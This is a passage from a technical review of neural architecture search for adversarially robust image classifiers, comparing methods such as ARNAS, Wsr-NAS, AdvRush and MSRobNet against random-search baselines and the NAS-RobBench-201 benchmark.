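### ARNAS: two losses and two kinds of cell

Ou and colleagues argued in 2022 that architecture design should complement adversarial training, not replace it. ARNAS, their 2024 search, follows that view. It trains the supernet's weights to minimize the adversarial loss, and looks for steps in the architecture parameters that reduce both the clean and the adversarial loss. Most earlier searches added the two goals with a fixed coefficient, so a step could improve one at the expense of the other.

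Let θ be the gradient of the clean loss with respect to α, and θ̄ the gradient of the adversarial loss multiplied by a coefficient λ, which is 0.1. ARNAS mixes them in the proportion that makes the combined vector as short as possible:

$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_{0 \le \gamma \le 1} \|\gamma\theta + (1-\gamma)\bar\theta\|_2^2 = \max\left(\min\left(\frac{(\bar\theta - \theta)^\top \bar\theta}{\|\theta - \bar\theta\|_2^2},\, 1\right),\, 0\right)$$

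Suppose θ = (3, 0) and θ̄ = (−1, 1). Their sum is (2, 1), and a short step of size s in the opposite direction lowers the clean loss by 6s but raises the scaled adversarial loss by s. The formula gives γ* = 5/17 and a combined vector of (3/17, 12/17). A short step of size s against this vector lowers both losses by 9s/17. If no direction improves both losses, the shortest combination is zero and the architecture does not change.

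*Effective, Efficient and Robust Neural Architecture Search* (2020) had already used this method, called the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, to balance accuracy, robustness and network size. The method still requires choosing a coefficient, because λ affects the result. The shortest combination leans towards the shorter gradient, so a smaller λ unexpectedly gives the adversarial loss more influence on the step.

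In one comparison, replacing a fixed coefficient with this method raised clean accuracy from 85.04% to 85.92% and also raised robust accuracy. Changing the search space made a larger difference.

A DARTS network uses the same normal cell at every depth. The two reduction cells divide the network into thirds, and ARNAS gives the last third its own cell design. It also changes the number of channels. The usual network doubles them at both reduction cells, a ratio of 1-2-4. ARNAS doubles them only at the first, a ratio of 1-2-2, and starts with more channels to keep the parameter count similar. Ou and colleagues tested the alternatives:

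| Part with its own cell design | Channels | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last third | 1-2-2 | 85.92% | 55.87% |
| First third | 1-2-2 | 81.71% | 52.51% |
| Middle third | 1-2-2 | 80.36% | 50.74% |
| Last third | 1-2-3 | 83.04% | 53.03% |
| Last third | 1-2-4 | 82.99% | 52.36% |
| None | 1-2-4 | 83.16% | 51.82% |

The full design beats the conventional one in the last row by 4.05 points under PGD-20. (The paper's text gives 2.78, which does not match its table.) With the conventional channels, using different cells in the last third adds 0.5 points. The remaining 3.5 points appear when the channels change from 1-2-4 to 1-2-2. The table has no row with identical cells and 1-2-2 channels, so different cells may not be necessary for most of the gain.

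Shifting channels from the last third of the network to earlier parts also adds computation, even if the number of parameters stays the same, because a convolution applies each of its weights at every position in the feature map and the maps are larger early in the network. ARNAS needs 1.27 billion operations per image, compared with 669 million for AdvRush. Ou and colleagues infer that robustness depends on the amount of computation as well as the number of parameters. If so, part of the 3.4-point lead over AdvRush that they report under AutoAttack comes from using almost twice the computation.

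Results outside CIFAR-10 are mixed. Under PGD-20, ARNAS was 3.7 points more accurate than P-DARTS on CIFAR-100 and 2.4 points more accurate on SVHN. On Tiny-ImageNet, its accuracy under FGSM was 50.00%, almost twice that of its competitors, and Ou and colleagues concluded that searched networks can transfer to harder tasks. But its accuracy under PGD-20 was 21.49%, below P-DARTS (22.74%) and the hand-designed WideResNet-34-12 (24.83%). The high FGSM figure probably reflects overfitting to weak attacks.

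### Several attack strengths at once

All of these searches aim at a single attack size. The Wsr-NAS search of Cheng, Li and colleagues, in *Neural Architecture Search for Wide Spectrum Adversarial Robustness*, optimizes for several at once. Its objective is a weighted sum of the clean loss and the adversarial losses at n strengths:

$$\min \; a\,\hat L_{\text{clean}} + b \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i \hat L_{\varepsilon_i}, \qquad a + b = 1, \quad \sum_i \beta_i = 1$$

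By default a is 0.8 and b is 0.2. The hats mark predicted losses. Running PGD separately at every strength would be slow, so Wsr-NAS uses two small auxiliary networks. The first takes an image and the attacks computed at a few strengths, and estimates the attack at other strengths. The second predicts all the losses from the architecture parameters. The search then updates the architecture using the second network's gradient, instead of differentiating the supernet's loss on every set of adversarial examples.

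The estimated attacks work reasonably well. On seven test networks with an average clean accuracy of 73.0%, real attacks reduced accuracy to 38.7% and the estimated ones to 43.6%. Interpolating between known attacks reduced accuracy only to 67.4%.

The main results are robust accuracies after PGD-7 adversarial training, measured at four attack sizes on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The usual attack size of 8/255 is about 0.03 on this scale.

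| Network | Clean | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.25 | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-large | 78.6% | 49.4% | 3.1% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 13.8% |
| AdvRush | 82.0% | 48.7% | 22.3% | 10.8% | 4.9% | 21.7% |
| RACL | 80.7% | 47.9% | 22.4% | 14.0% | 9.4% | 23.4% |
| WsrNet-Basic | 80.8% | 48.9% | 22.3% | 15.7% | 12.4% | 24.8% |
| WsrNet-Robust | 78.3% | 48.4% | 27.2% | 20.3% | 15.5% | 27.9% |

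WsrNet-Basic, with 4.5 million parameters, leads AdvRush by 3.1 points on average. The gain comes entirely from large attacks, with almost no difference at an attack size of 0.03. At 0.25, the attacker can shift each pixel value by a quarter of its full range. People can easily see changes that large, so this is a different kind of threat from the usual one.

The last row makes it doubtful that the architecture explains the gains. WsrNet-Robust has the same architecture as WsrNet-Basic but different training settings, and it gains another 3.1 points. Training settings therefore matter as much here as the difference between WsrNet-Basic and AdvRush. Cheng and colleagues tuned these settings for AdvRush, RACL and their own networks but apparently not for RobNet-large, which may be why it collapses at 0.10.

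They also tested whether searching at more strengths helps, training the final networks with TRADES. Using real attacks throughout, searches at one, three and six strengths produced networks that averaged 21.7%, 22.1% and 22.9%, a small but consistent gain. AdvRush averaged only 15.8% after the same training, well below even the single-strength search, so most of the lead must come from something in the method other than the number of strengths. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that at 0.03 their networks can be one or two points less robust than the best existing ones.

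### Searches since 2025

New differentiable searches for adversarial robustness have become rare. The newest one listed in the 2026 survey by Gambella and colleagues is Wsr-NAS, from 2023, though the list omits ARNAS and *LRNAS* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, March 2025).

LRNAS is a differentiable search for small robust networks. It starts from the premise that better robustness often requires a larger network. The usual remedy is to combine adversarial training with model compression, which shrinks an existing network, whereas LRNAS searches for a small one directly. Small networks suit devices with little memory. ARNAS instead holds the parameter count roughly fixed and lets computation grow.

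### What the searched cells have in common

Mok and colleagues compared P-DARTS with five cells found using their regularizer and six found by training on adversarial examples. They scored each by the harmonic mean of its clean and robust accuracy. The higher-scoring cells had more separable convolutions and fewer operations without parameters, such as pooling and skip connections. The six cells from adversarial training had at most two separable convolutions each and relied mostly on pooling, skip connections and dilated convolutions, whose filters sample pixels that are spread apart.

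This pattern separates the AdvRush cells from the poor ones but can't explain why AdvRush beats P-DARTS. Both have nine separable convolutions, and P-DARTS has fewer pooling operations and skip connections. Size is another possible explanation, because the five AdvRush networks have 3.7 to 4.2 million parameters, P-DARTS has 3.4 million, and the six poor networks have 2.1 to 3.0 million.

Mok and colleagues also suggested that a diverse mix of operations helps, because two of the smaller networks scored about as well as some larger ones after standard training. After adversarial training, however, both scored lower than P-DARTS and all five AdvRush networks. The width and depth of a cell had no clear relation to its score.

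ARNAS suggests that robustness depends on where operations are placed in the network. Ou and colleagues ran their search four times and counted the operations in the ten best architectures from each run. Cells in the first two thirds of the network mostly used separable convolutions, with a few dilated ones and skip connections. Cells in the last third mostly used dilated convolutions and had no skip connections. They argue that extra parameters help accuracy but harm robustness, so the layers near the output do better with dilated convolutions, which have fewer parameters.

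This could reconcile the two studies, since AdvRush had to use the same normal cell everywhere and could not confine dilated convolutions to the end. But the ten architectures from each search are probably alike, so all forty provide only about as much evidence as four independent ones. Ou and colleagues also never swapped the two kinds of cell in a finished network, which would have directly tested whether their order matters.

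The cells of RNAS-H and RNAS-L were densely connected, which Qian and colleagues took as agreement with Guo and colleagues. However, the selection rule Qian and colleagues describe keeps the strongest operation on every edge, without the DARTS limit of two inputs per node. Some of the density may come from this rule rather than from the search.

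## Do searches beat random choice?

When every network gets the same adversarial training, cells found by AdvRush and competing methods usually beat those found by ordinary searches by a few points at most. A lead that small may have little to do with the search. If nearly every cell in the search space trains well, a researcher could pick one at random and get most of the benefit.

A searched cell can be compared with a single random cell or with random search, which draws many cells, evaluates them all and keeps the best. Random search is a much higher standard because it benefits from selection. If robust accuracies in a search space followed a bell curve, the best of 10 random cells would on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 would be 2.5 above it.

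Guo and colleagues sampled 1,000 networks for RobNet, and the best had a little under two points more robust accuracy than the average. In that space, a single random cell was usually almost as good as the best one, although the sample seems to have been skewed towards dense cells.

### A table of 6,466 adversarially trained networks

A proper comparison of search algorithms takes many runs of each, and evaluating the candidates in every run takes a lot of adversarial training. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (Wu, Liu and colleagues) provides NAS-RobBench-201, a table of results from training every network in a small search space. Anyone can now test a search algorithm in that space by looking up its candidates instead of training them.

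The search space comes from NAS-Bench-201, an older table of networks with standard training. Its cell has four nodes, and each node takes input from all earlier ones, which gives 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 edges. Each edge carries one of five operations: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection or "zero". That makes 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, but many are equivalent, which leaves only 6,466 distinct ones. For example, if every edge leaving a node is "zero", the operations on the edges into it have no effect.

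Wu and colleagues trained each of these for 50 epochs against PGD-7 at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120, a version of ImageNet with 120 classes and 16×16-pixel images. With three random seeds per dataset, this took about 58,000 training runs and 107,000 GPU hours. They then measured clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM and PGD-20 at both 3/255 and 8/255, and under AutoAttack at 8/255.

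The best cell on CIFAR-10 reaches 79.4% accuracy on clean images and 48.2% under PGD-20 at 8/255. This is about level with RobNet-small, which was trained for 200 epochs, so these are reasonable networks despite the short schedule. The cells also rank similarly on all three datasets.

The PGD figures seem trustworthy too. At 3/255, the most robust cell without any "zero" edges has 69.2% accuracy under PGD and 69.3% under the gradient-free Square Attack, so there is no sign that useless gradients weakened PGD. Of the cells Wu and colleagues checked this way, only one, which has four "zero" edges, had lower accuracy under Square Attack than under PGD, and the difference was one percentage point.

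### How the searches compared

Wu and colleagues tried three general-purpose algorithms on CIFAR-10: random search, local search and regularized evolution. Local search starts from a random cell and looks up the cells that differ from it on one edge. There are up to 24, because each of the six edges has four alternatives. The search then moves to the best of these cells and repeats until none is better. Regularized evolution keeps a population of cells, repeatedly copies a good one with a random change, and discards the oldest. Each algorithm could look up 150 cells per run, and the results are averages over 100 runs.

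Wu and colleagues also ran DARTS and AdvRush, which train a supernet instead and use the table only to look up the score of their final cell. The "guide" column gives the accuracy that each of the other algorithms was set to maximize. PGD takes 20 steps throughout.

| Search | Guide | Clean | PGD at 3/255 | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best cell in the table | – | 79.4% | 69.2% | 48.2% |
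| Local search | PGD at 8/255 | 79.4% | 68.9% | 48.1% |
| Regularized evolution | PGD at 8/255 | 78.9% | 68.6% | 47.8% |
| Random search | PGD at 8/255 | 77.1% | 67.1% | 47.1% |
| Local search | clean | 79.6% | 69.2% | 47.8% |
| Regularized evolution | clean | 79.1% | 68.8% | 47.6% |
| Random search | clean | 77.9% | 67.6% | 47.0% |
| AdvRush | supernet | 58.7% | 48.9% | 33.0% |
| DARTS | supernet | 33.2% | 28.5% | 21.3% |

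("Best" means the highest average over all the robustness measures, which is why local search can find a cell with higher clean accuracy.)

Random search guided by PGD accuracy came within 1.1 points of the best cell at 8/255, and local search came within 0.1. A search strategy therefore helps, but it could add only about a point over random search, and some of that may be luck. The highest of several thousand noisy entries probably owes part of its score to lucky training runs, even after averaging three seeds. If the final scores come from the same entries that the algorithms searched, part of local search's lead over random search is also due to this luck, and retraining the winning cells with new seeds would shrink the lead.

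Random search does well because 150 draws usually include a cell near the top of the ranking. If every distinct cell is equally likely to be drawn, the best of 150 ranks on average about 43rd out of 6,466, in the top 0.7%. The chance of drawing at least one cell from the top 1% is 78%. These percentages would be practically the same for a space of a trillion cells. Random search does badly only when a handful of cells are far better than the rest of the top 1%, which is not the case in this space.

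Choosing a single random cell would be much riskier. Wu and colleagues report FGSM accuracies on CIFAR-10 from about 40% to 70%, evidently for the 3/255 attack, since the best cell has 69.8% under it. A good algorithm easily beats one random cell but barely beats the best of 150 random cells.

### Why did DARTS and AdvRush do so badly?

AdvRush finished 14 points below random search, and DARTS finished 26 points below it. Both probably fail even the easier test. Under FGSM at 3/255, AdvRush's cell has 49.2% accuracy, in the lower third of the range above, and DARTS's cell has 28.6%, below the range. Under PGD at 8/255, AdvRush's cell did about as well as the best cell with only two operations (the other four of its six edges are set to "zero"), which has 31.9% accuracy.

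The comparison is not entirely fair, because some algorithms could look up the true accuracies of 150 trained networks and others could not. Without the benchmark's table of accuracies, training those networks would take 11 or 12 GPU days at the benchmark's average rate. But most of the training-free scores that Wu and colleagues used to rate candidate networks did as well as random search, so a lack of information about trained networks can't be the main problem.

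DARTS chose a bad cell even for clean accuracy, its only objective, so the robustness objective isn't the main problem either. Its cell had a clean accuracy of 33.2%, while random search found cells with 77%. Those figures come from adversarially trained networks, but the cells rank almost the same by clean accuracy after standard training (a correlation of 0.977).

The most likely explanation is DARTS's well-known tendency to fill cells with skip connections. A skip connection has no weights to learn, so early in the search, while the convolutions are still poorly trained, it passes the signal on better than they do, and its share of the mix of operations grows. The supernet still works because its convolutions never switch off completely, but the finished cell loses them.

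In the NAS-Bench-201 space, a search can put skip connections on all six edges. The second node would then hold a copy of the cell's input, the third node twice the input, and the last node four times the input. A network of such cells could learn only through the few fixed layers outside them. A clean accuracy of 33.2% would fit a network with very few convolutions, but this is a guess, because Wu and colleagues do not report which cells DARTS and AdvRush chose.

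Searches in the DARTS space show signs of the same tendency. Mok and colleagues counted the operations in the cells they found by training on adversarial examples. In each of the two searches that switched to an adversarial loss after 50 ordinary epochs, 12 of the 16 chosen operations had no weights. Six of those 12 were skip connections in one search and seven in the other, and the rest were pooling. The resulting networks still reached 46.5% and 46.8% accuracy under PGD-20, about six points below AdvRush, so four convolutions per pair of cells were apparently enough for a usable network. The same tendency could ruin a network in a space that allows cells with no convolutions.

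AdvRush is exposed to this weakness because the first 50 of its 60 epochs are ordinary DARTS. Its settings may have made this worse. Mok and colleagues used the DARTS supernet and set the strength of the smoothness penalty, γ, to 0.01 so that the penalty would be on a similar scale to the validation loss. They found that too strong a penalty made the validation loss explode. The same γ could be far too strong or too weak in a supernet with other operations and wiring, but Wu and colleagues used the official AdvRush code and mention no retuning. For DARTS, they used the weaker version without the look-ahead step.

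AdvRush beat DARTS by 11.7 points, so the smoothness penalty may have helped. But Wu and colleagues give only one figure for each method and don't report the spread or the number of runs, so some of the gap may be luck. Mok and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the result. The penalty might work better if it were tuned for this search space, which nobody seems to have done. Still, the result suggests that AdvRush is fragile, and that someone who used the published code on a new search space could do much worse than with random search.

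### Searching by clean accuracy alone

Local search guided only by clean accuracy found cells with an average accuracy of 47.8% under PGD at 8/255. Guiding it by PGD accuracy added 0.3 points. The gain was 0.2 points for regularized evolution and 0.1 for random search. Wu and colleagues conclude that searching by robust accuracy finds more robust cells, but their results support this only at 8/255. Under PGD at 3/255, all three algorithms found slightly more robust cells when guided by clean accuracy.

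It makes little difference whether clean accuracy or PGD accuracy guides the search because, after adversarial training, the cells rank in nearly the same order on both. The Spearman correlation between clean accuracy and PGD accuracy at 8/255 is 0.985.

Clean and PGD accuracy could correlate this closely overall and still be unrelated among the top 800 cells, which are the ones that matter for a search. Suppose the cells fall into eight equal tiers of quality, and the two measures agree on every cell's tier but order the cells within each tier at random. The Spearman correlation would still be 1 − 1/8², or about 0.984. The plots by Wu and colleagues show better agreement among poor cells than among good ones. Local search using clean accuracy still reached 47.8%, so the two measures must be at least somewhat related among the top cells, but the correlation alone doesn't show this.

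The overall agreement could be much weaker in a space with fewer bad cells. Ning and colleagues compared clean accuracy with PGD-7 accuracy for 200 random architectures with RobNet-style cells and found a Kendall rank correlation of only 0.282. Kendall's measure usually gives lower values than Spearman's, but a Spearman correlation of 0.985 would correspond to a Kendall correlation of roughly 0.9, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the whole gap. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, since Ning and colleagues used weights inherited from a supernet and Wu and colleagues trained every network separately.

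Clean accuracy is clearly useful for avoiding bad cells, but its usefulness for choosing the most robust of several good ones probably depends on the search space.

### What such a small space can show

The DARTS space is vastly larger than this one. Each of the four intermediate nodes in a finished DARTS cell has two inputs, which allows 1 × 3 × 6 × 10 = 180 wirings. Each of the eight connections can use any of seven operations, so there are about a billion possible cells. Pairing every normal cell with every reduction cell gives roughly 10¹⁸ networks, the figure that *Scalable Reinforcement Learning-based Neural Architecture Search* (2024) also uses. The paper cites an observation by White and colleagues that fairly simple algorithms such as local search tend to do well in small search spaces.

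Local search's near-perfect result may not carry over to larger spaces. In NAS-RobBench-201, 150 lookups cover over 2% of the distinct cells, and any cell can be reached from any other in at most six changes. Random search would still find cells in the top 1% of a larger space, but nobody knows how much better than these the very best cells would be. More generally, the paper that introduced *confopt* (2025), a software library for differentiable searches, cites earlier work in which search algorithms' results persistently failed to generalize from one benchmark to another.

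The space also excludes most of the design ideas behind the robust searches:

- Each edge carries one operation, so it can't have both a convolution and a skip connection, as it can in RobNet.
- All cells in a network are the same, which rules out RobNet-free and the separate cell design that ARNAS uses in the last third of the network.
- It has no separable or dilated convolutions, although the cells from AdvRush and ARNAS rely on them.

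Wu and colleagues list the small number of architectures and the absence of vision Transformers as limitations. Their table can reveal an unreliable algorithm, and it shows that good cells can be easy to find by chance, but it can't show whether RobNet-free or ARNAS is better than a random architecture from its own search space.

A table covering a larger space would help, but none seems to have appeared since. Jung and colleagues had published robustness results for the same 6,466 cells a year earlier in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023), but for networks with standard training.

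### Random baselines in the method papers

Without a larger table, each new method needs a random baseline from its own search space, and several of the main papers don't provide one. Mok and colleagues compared AdvRush with two hand-designed networks and four searched ones. Their closest equivalent to a control was DARTS run for the same number of epochs without the penalty, which tests the penalty but not the search as a whole. In their main comparison, Qian and colleagues tested their two RNAS networks against eleven others, none of them chosen at random.

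Each RobNet with identical cells was the best of 50 filtered random candidates. Testing the filter would require fully training the best of 50 unfiltered candidates, chosen in the same way, but Guo and colleagues report no such network.

*On Adversarial Robustness* samples architectures from the DARTS space at random but does not train them adversarially. It therefore provides no baseline for AdvRush or RNAS, whose main results come from adversarially trained networks.

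Some of Mok and colleagues' results hint at how a random DARTS cell might do. They remark that architectures from the DARTS space are generally more robust than hand-designed ones. Under PGD-20, ResNet-18 had 45.9% accuracy, all six cells from their unsuccessful adversarial searches did better, and the ordinary P-DARTS search reached 51.3%. Much of AdvRush's 7.2-point lead over ResNet-18 probably comes from the search space, in which case a random cell would share that part of it. But AdvRush is nearly seven points ahead of the worst of those six cells, so robustness also varies considerably within the space.

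Ning and colleagues made the most informative comparison. Their method scores each candidate in eight supernets of different widths, then uses the trend to predict how it will do at the size of the final network. As a baseline, they searched with a single supernet and widened the result to the same amount of computation. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 under PGD-100:

| Operations per image | Eight supernets | One supernet |
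|---|---|---|
| about 1,560 million | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| about 2,000 million | 53.2% | 52.7% |

The more elaborate search gained half a point at both sizes. That gain is uncertain, because the figures in the middle column are averages of four training runs, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.5 points, and Ning and colleagues give only one figure for each baseline. How far either search improves on a random architecture of the same size is unknown. Ning and colleagues could have measured this by widening and fully training a few of the 200 random architectures they had already drawn to set up their method.

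## Dense wiring or more parameters?

The best-known explanation for why some cells are more robust than others is the density of their wiring. When Guo and colleagues sampled 1,000 cells for RobNet, those with more of their possible operations switched on were more robust. But denser cells also tend to have more convolutions and therefore more parameters, and the extra parameters could be the real reason they are more robust.

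### Two cells with the same density

A RobNet cell with 14 of its 28 switches on has a density of 0.5, whether each of its 14 edges has only a convolution or only an identity operation.

A 3×3 separable convolution on C channels needs 9C weights to filter the channels and C² to mix them. With 64 channels that makes 4,672 weights, so the first cell has about 65,000 and the second has none. The second cell only passes on multiples of the sum of its inputs, so it hardly computes anything, like the NAS-Bench-201 cell filled with skip connections.

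Random samples rarely contain such extremes, but density and size are still correlated in them. If each switch is on or off independently with the same probability, the correlation between the number of convolutions and the density is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Density would therefore predict robustness fairly well even if only the number of convolutions affected it.

RobNet's linear classifier suggests that identity operations may matter too. Of its 28 weights, 14 belong to identity operations, which have no parameters, and almost all 28 were positive. If identity operations made no difference, about half of their weights should have been negative. Parameter count alone can't explain why so few were, but the supernet's possible bias towards dense cells might.

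### Dense connections in hand-designed networks

The RobNet paper's other evidence for dense wiring is that DenseNet-121 beats WideResNet-28-10, which has five times as many parameters. But the lead is only 0.8 points under PGD-20, which is small compared with the effect of training settings.

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) compares several networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the same recipe. WideResNet-34-10 is a deeper, and so larger, version of WideResNet-28-10.

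| Network | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.38% | 56.22% | 51.58% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Here the WideResNet is slightly ahead. Its score depends heavily on weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training. Under PGD-10 it reached 56.60% with a weight decay of 0.0005, 52.08% with 0.0002 and 49.45% with 0.0001. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* traces the popular value of 0.0002 to Mądry and colleagues. Guo and colleagues say they followed Mądry's training procedure, so the WideResNet in RobNet's table may have scored several points lower than it could have. The same setting may have lowered DenseNet's score too, but nobody has reported by how much.

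DenseNet-121 is still impressive for its size. ResNet-18 has 60% more parameters and is 3.1 points less robust under AutoAttack. But the two networks differ greatly in depth as well as density, with 121 layers in DenseNet-121 and 18 in ResNet-18.

In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) varied the dense connections while keeping the number of parameters at 25.56 million. They started from ResNet-50, in which each block of layers receives the output of the block before it, and let each block receive the outputs of up to five preceding blocks. They trained all five versions on ImageNet and attacked them at 4/255.

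| Preceding blocks feeding each block | Clean | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary ResNet-50) | 56.09% | 30.43% |
| 2 | 55.93% | 30.73% |
| 3 | 53.45% | 29.39% |
| 4 | 55.02% | 30.52% |
| 5 | 54.45% | 30.07% |

Peng and colleagues concluded that dense connections do not benefit robustness. Adding these connections introduces almost no weights, so it is close to switching on more identity operations in a RobNet cell while leaving the convolutions alone. This is the most direct test of the density claim so far. However, ResNet-50 already has a shortcut around every block, so the test can't show how dense connections affect a network without shortcuts. Every figure also comes from a fast form of adversarial training that uses FGSM for only 15 epochs.

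In the same paper, DenseNet-161 (29 million parameters) reached 35.35% accuracy under PGD-10 after the same fast training. It beat both ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2, which has 69 million parameters and reached 34.10%. DenseNet seems to be a good design for adversarial training, but the reason may be something other than its dense connections, such as its depth.

### How far size explains robustness

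Within a single family, larger networks are usually more robust. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, ResNets with 12, 26, 45 and 60 million parameters scored 24.64%, 30.43%, 33.90% and 35.85%. In RobNet's own sample, robust accuracy also rose steadily with the number of convolutions.

*On Adversarial Robustness* reports that adding parameters raised clean and robust accuracy in four of five families, but only up to 20 to 25 million parameters. Those networks had no adversarial training, and the ResNets above kept improving well past that point, so the threshold probably doesn't apply generally.

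Weight decay can even reverse the effect. WideResNet-34-20 is twice as wide as WideResNet-34-10. Under PGD-10, the wider network was 1.0 point more robust with a weight decay of 0.0005, but 0.7 points less robust with 0.0002. Under AutoAttack, it was more robust at both settings, by 1.1 and 0.3 points. Comparing small and large networks at one poorly chosen setting could easily lead to the wrong conclusion about capacity.

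The location of the parameters also matters. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that reducing capacity in the deeper layers, up to a limit, made networks more robust. *GRAPE* (2026) cites this result to argue that capacity "is not a one-dimensional concept".

Wiring can also affect robustness at a fixed size. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) split the convolutions in a very large residual network into smaller ones that feed into one another. This reduced the parameter count slightly, from 265 to 262 million, and barely changed the computation, but accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 rose from 57.50% to 59.48%. The standard deviations across repeated runs were below 0.3 points. Parameter count can't explain the gain, although RobNet's density doesn't measure this kind of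 wiring change.

### Searching at a fixed amount of computation

Ning and colleagues designed the search that produced the MSRobNet architectures around the problem of unequal sizes. They measured size by the amount of computation instead of the number of parameters.

A supernet gives every candidate the same number of channels, but some wirings need far more computation than others. With 44 initial channels, the candidates in one RobNet-style space range from 304 to 1,344 million operations per image. The heavier ones tend to score better, so the search favours them. Researchers then usually widen the chosen network to its final size, but a lighter candidate could have been widened more. The computation in a convolution grows roughly with the square of the number of channels, so with a limit of 2,000 million operations, the lightest candidate could have about 113 initial channels and the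 heaviest only about 54. Their scores at 44 channels don't show which would be better at that limit.

Ning and colleagues' solution, called multi-shot search, estimates each candidate's score at the target size:

1. Train eight supernets against PGD-7, with between 12 and 64 initial channels.
2. Score the candidate in all eight, using the average of its clean and robust accuracy.
3. Fit a curve to the eight scores as a function of computation.
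4. Read off the curve's value at the target, and search for the candidate with the highest value.

The curve has to level off, because extra capacity brings less and less benefit. They chose

$$f(x) = \frac{a}{1 + (x/e^b)^c}$$

where x is the amount of computation and a, b and c are fitted separately for each candidate. When c is negative, the score rises towards a ceiling of a, and it is half the ceiling when x = e^b. For example, with a = 0.70, e^b = 10 million and c = −0.5, the predicted score is 0.583 at 250 million operations, 0.636 at 1,000 million and 0.654 at 2,000 million.

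They chose this formula from seven candidates. To test the candidates, they hid the scores from one supernet, predicted them from the others, and compared the predicted and actual rankings of 200 random architectures. The average Spearman correlation was high, at 0.921, but this only shows that the curve can predict scores in another supernet. They didn't test whether it can rank separately trained networks.

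Two of the architectures they found show how the ranking can change with width. The first came from a search with only the 24-channel supernet, and the second from a multi-shot search with a target of 2,000 million operations. Each entry gives the score, with millions of operations in brackets.

| Search | 24 channels | 44 channels | 64 channels | Predicted at 2,000 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
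| One supernet | 59.4% (329) | 62.3% (1,037) | 63.6% (2,140) | 63.4% |
| Eight supernets | 57.2% (261) | 62.0% (826) | 64.8% (1,708) | 66.0% |

At 24 channels the first architecture leads by 2.2 points, but at 64 channels it trails by 1.2 points. The second architecture needs about a fifth less computation at each width. Identity operations need almost no computation, so the second architecture probably has more of them and fewer convolutions. This suggests that a single supernet can exaggerate the value of filling a cell with convolutions, because the search never tests using the same computation for more channels.

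The prediction of 66.0% looks too high. Going from 1,228 to 1,708 million operations raised this architecture's score by only 0.2 points, yet the curve predicts another 1.2 points from a smaller increase in operations. A search that picks the highest of many predictions will tend to pick one that is too high. The risk is greatest for light architectures, whose curves must extend beyond the largest supernet.

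### MSRobNet against RobNet-large

At about 2,000 million operations, Ning and colleagues compared their final network with RobNet-large on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Millions of parameters | Millions of operations | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-large | 6.89 | 2,060 | 78.6% | 49.4% | 49.2% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.42 | 10,189 | 85.7% | 50.5% | 50.3% |
| MSRobNet-2000 | 6.46 | 2,009 | 85.7% | 53.6% | 53.2% |

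MSRobNet-2000 is nearly the same size as RobNet-large, but its accuracy is 7.1 points higher on clean data and 4.2 points higher under PGD-20. Taken at face value, this would mean wiring matters a great deal at a fixed size.

But the RobNet figures match those in the original RobNet paper, and Ning and colleagues trained their own networks differently. Their settings included a weight decay of 0.0005 and label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions. The two groups' ResNet-18 scores differ by 6.3 points under PGD-20, which is more than MSRobNet's lead, so training alone could explain the whole lead.

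The comparisons with identical training show much smaller differences, such as the half-point lead over a search with one supernet. Ning and colleagues also tried a simpler correction for size, dividing each candidate's score by its computation. This did slightly worse than ignoring size (52.4% against 52.7%). Computation varies more than fourfold between candidates, while scores vary much less, so dividing by computation mostly favors small candidates.

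More computation didn't help much either. The MSRobNets with targets of 1,000, 1,560 and 2,000 million operations scored 52.3%, 53.1% and 53.2% under PGD-100. On SVHN the smallest was the most robust, at 58.6%, while the other two scored 54.2% and 55.1%. RobNet-free, which Ning and colleagues retrained for this test, reached 56.9% with 1,560 million operations. Capacity doesn't determine how these networks rank in robustness. An architecture chosen for one budget on CIFAR-10 may also be a poor choice for the same budget on other data.

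### Operators and empty edges in NAS-RobBench-201

NAS-RobBench-201 avoids the problem of shared weights because Wu and colleagues trained every network separately. Its ten most robust cells on CIFAR-10 look very similar, with 3×3 convolutions on most edges and a skip connection on edge 4. In the usual numbering of this search space, edge 4 runs directly from the cell's input to its output, which makes these cells resemble ResNet blocks.

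The capacity explanation predicts the preference for 3×3 convolutions, which have more parameters than any other operation in the space. It doesn't predict the skip connection in the best cells, since replacing it with another convolution would add parameters. Density can't explain the choice of a skip connection over a convolution either, because an edge counts the same with either one. But the ten cells are so alike that they provide much less evidence than ten independent designs would.

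Wu and colleagues also report the most robust cell for each number of empty edges, meaning edges set to "zero":

| Empty edges (of six) | Clean | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5% | 48.3% |
| 1 | 79.3% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 47.1% |
| 3 | 74.6% | 44.4% |
| 4 | 53.2% | 31.9% |

This is weaker evidence for dense wiring than it first appears. The first two empty edges together cause a drop of only 1.2 points, so a cell with four working edges is almost as good as a full one. The next two cause a further drop of 15.2 points, but a cell with fewer than four working edges may simply have too few convolutions to work well.

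The comparison also does not control for size. Each empty edge removes a possible convolution, so the maximum number of convolutions falls from six in cells with no empty edges to two in cells with four. The groups also differ in size, since before duplicates are removed there are 4,096 ways to fill a cell with no empty edges but only 240 ways to fill one with four. The best cell in a larger group tends to be better than the best in a smaller one, even if the typical cells are equally good.

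### Patterns across the searches

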